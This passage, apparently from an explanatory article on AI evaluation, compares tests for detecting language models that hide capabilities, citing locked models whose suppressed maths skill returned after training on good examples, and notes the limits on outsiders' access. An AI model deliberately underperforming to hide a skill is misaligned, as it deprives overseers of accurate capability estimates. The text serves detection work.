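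The third test is the most direct, but it needs enough attempts and tasks that a model can't pass by guessing. It can also miss a well-hidden skill. One of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models produced too few correct solutions in mathematics for reinforcement learning to work well, but training on good examples restored the skill.

The tests work best together, but using them together requires access to the model from before the training and knowledge of the training data. A developer has both, while outsiders comparing finished commercial models usually have neither and can only check for transfer, by giving the model related tasks in an unfamiliar setup.
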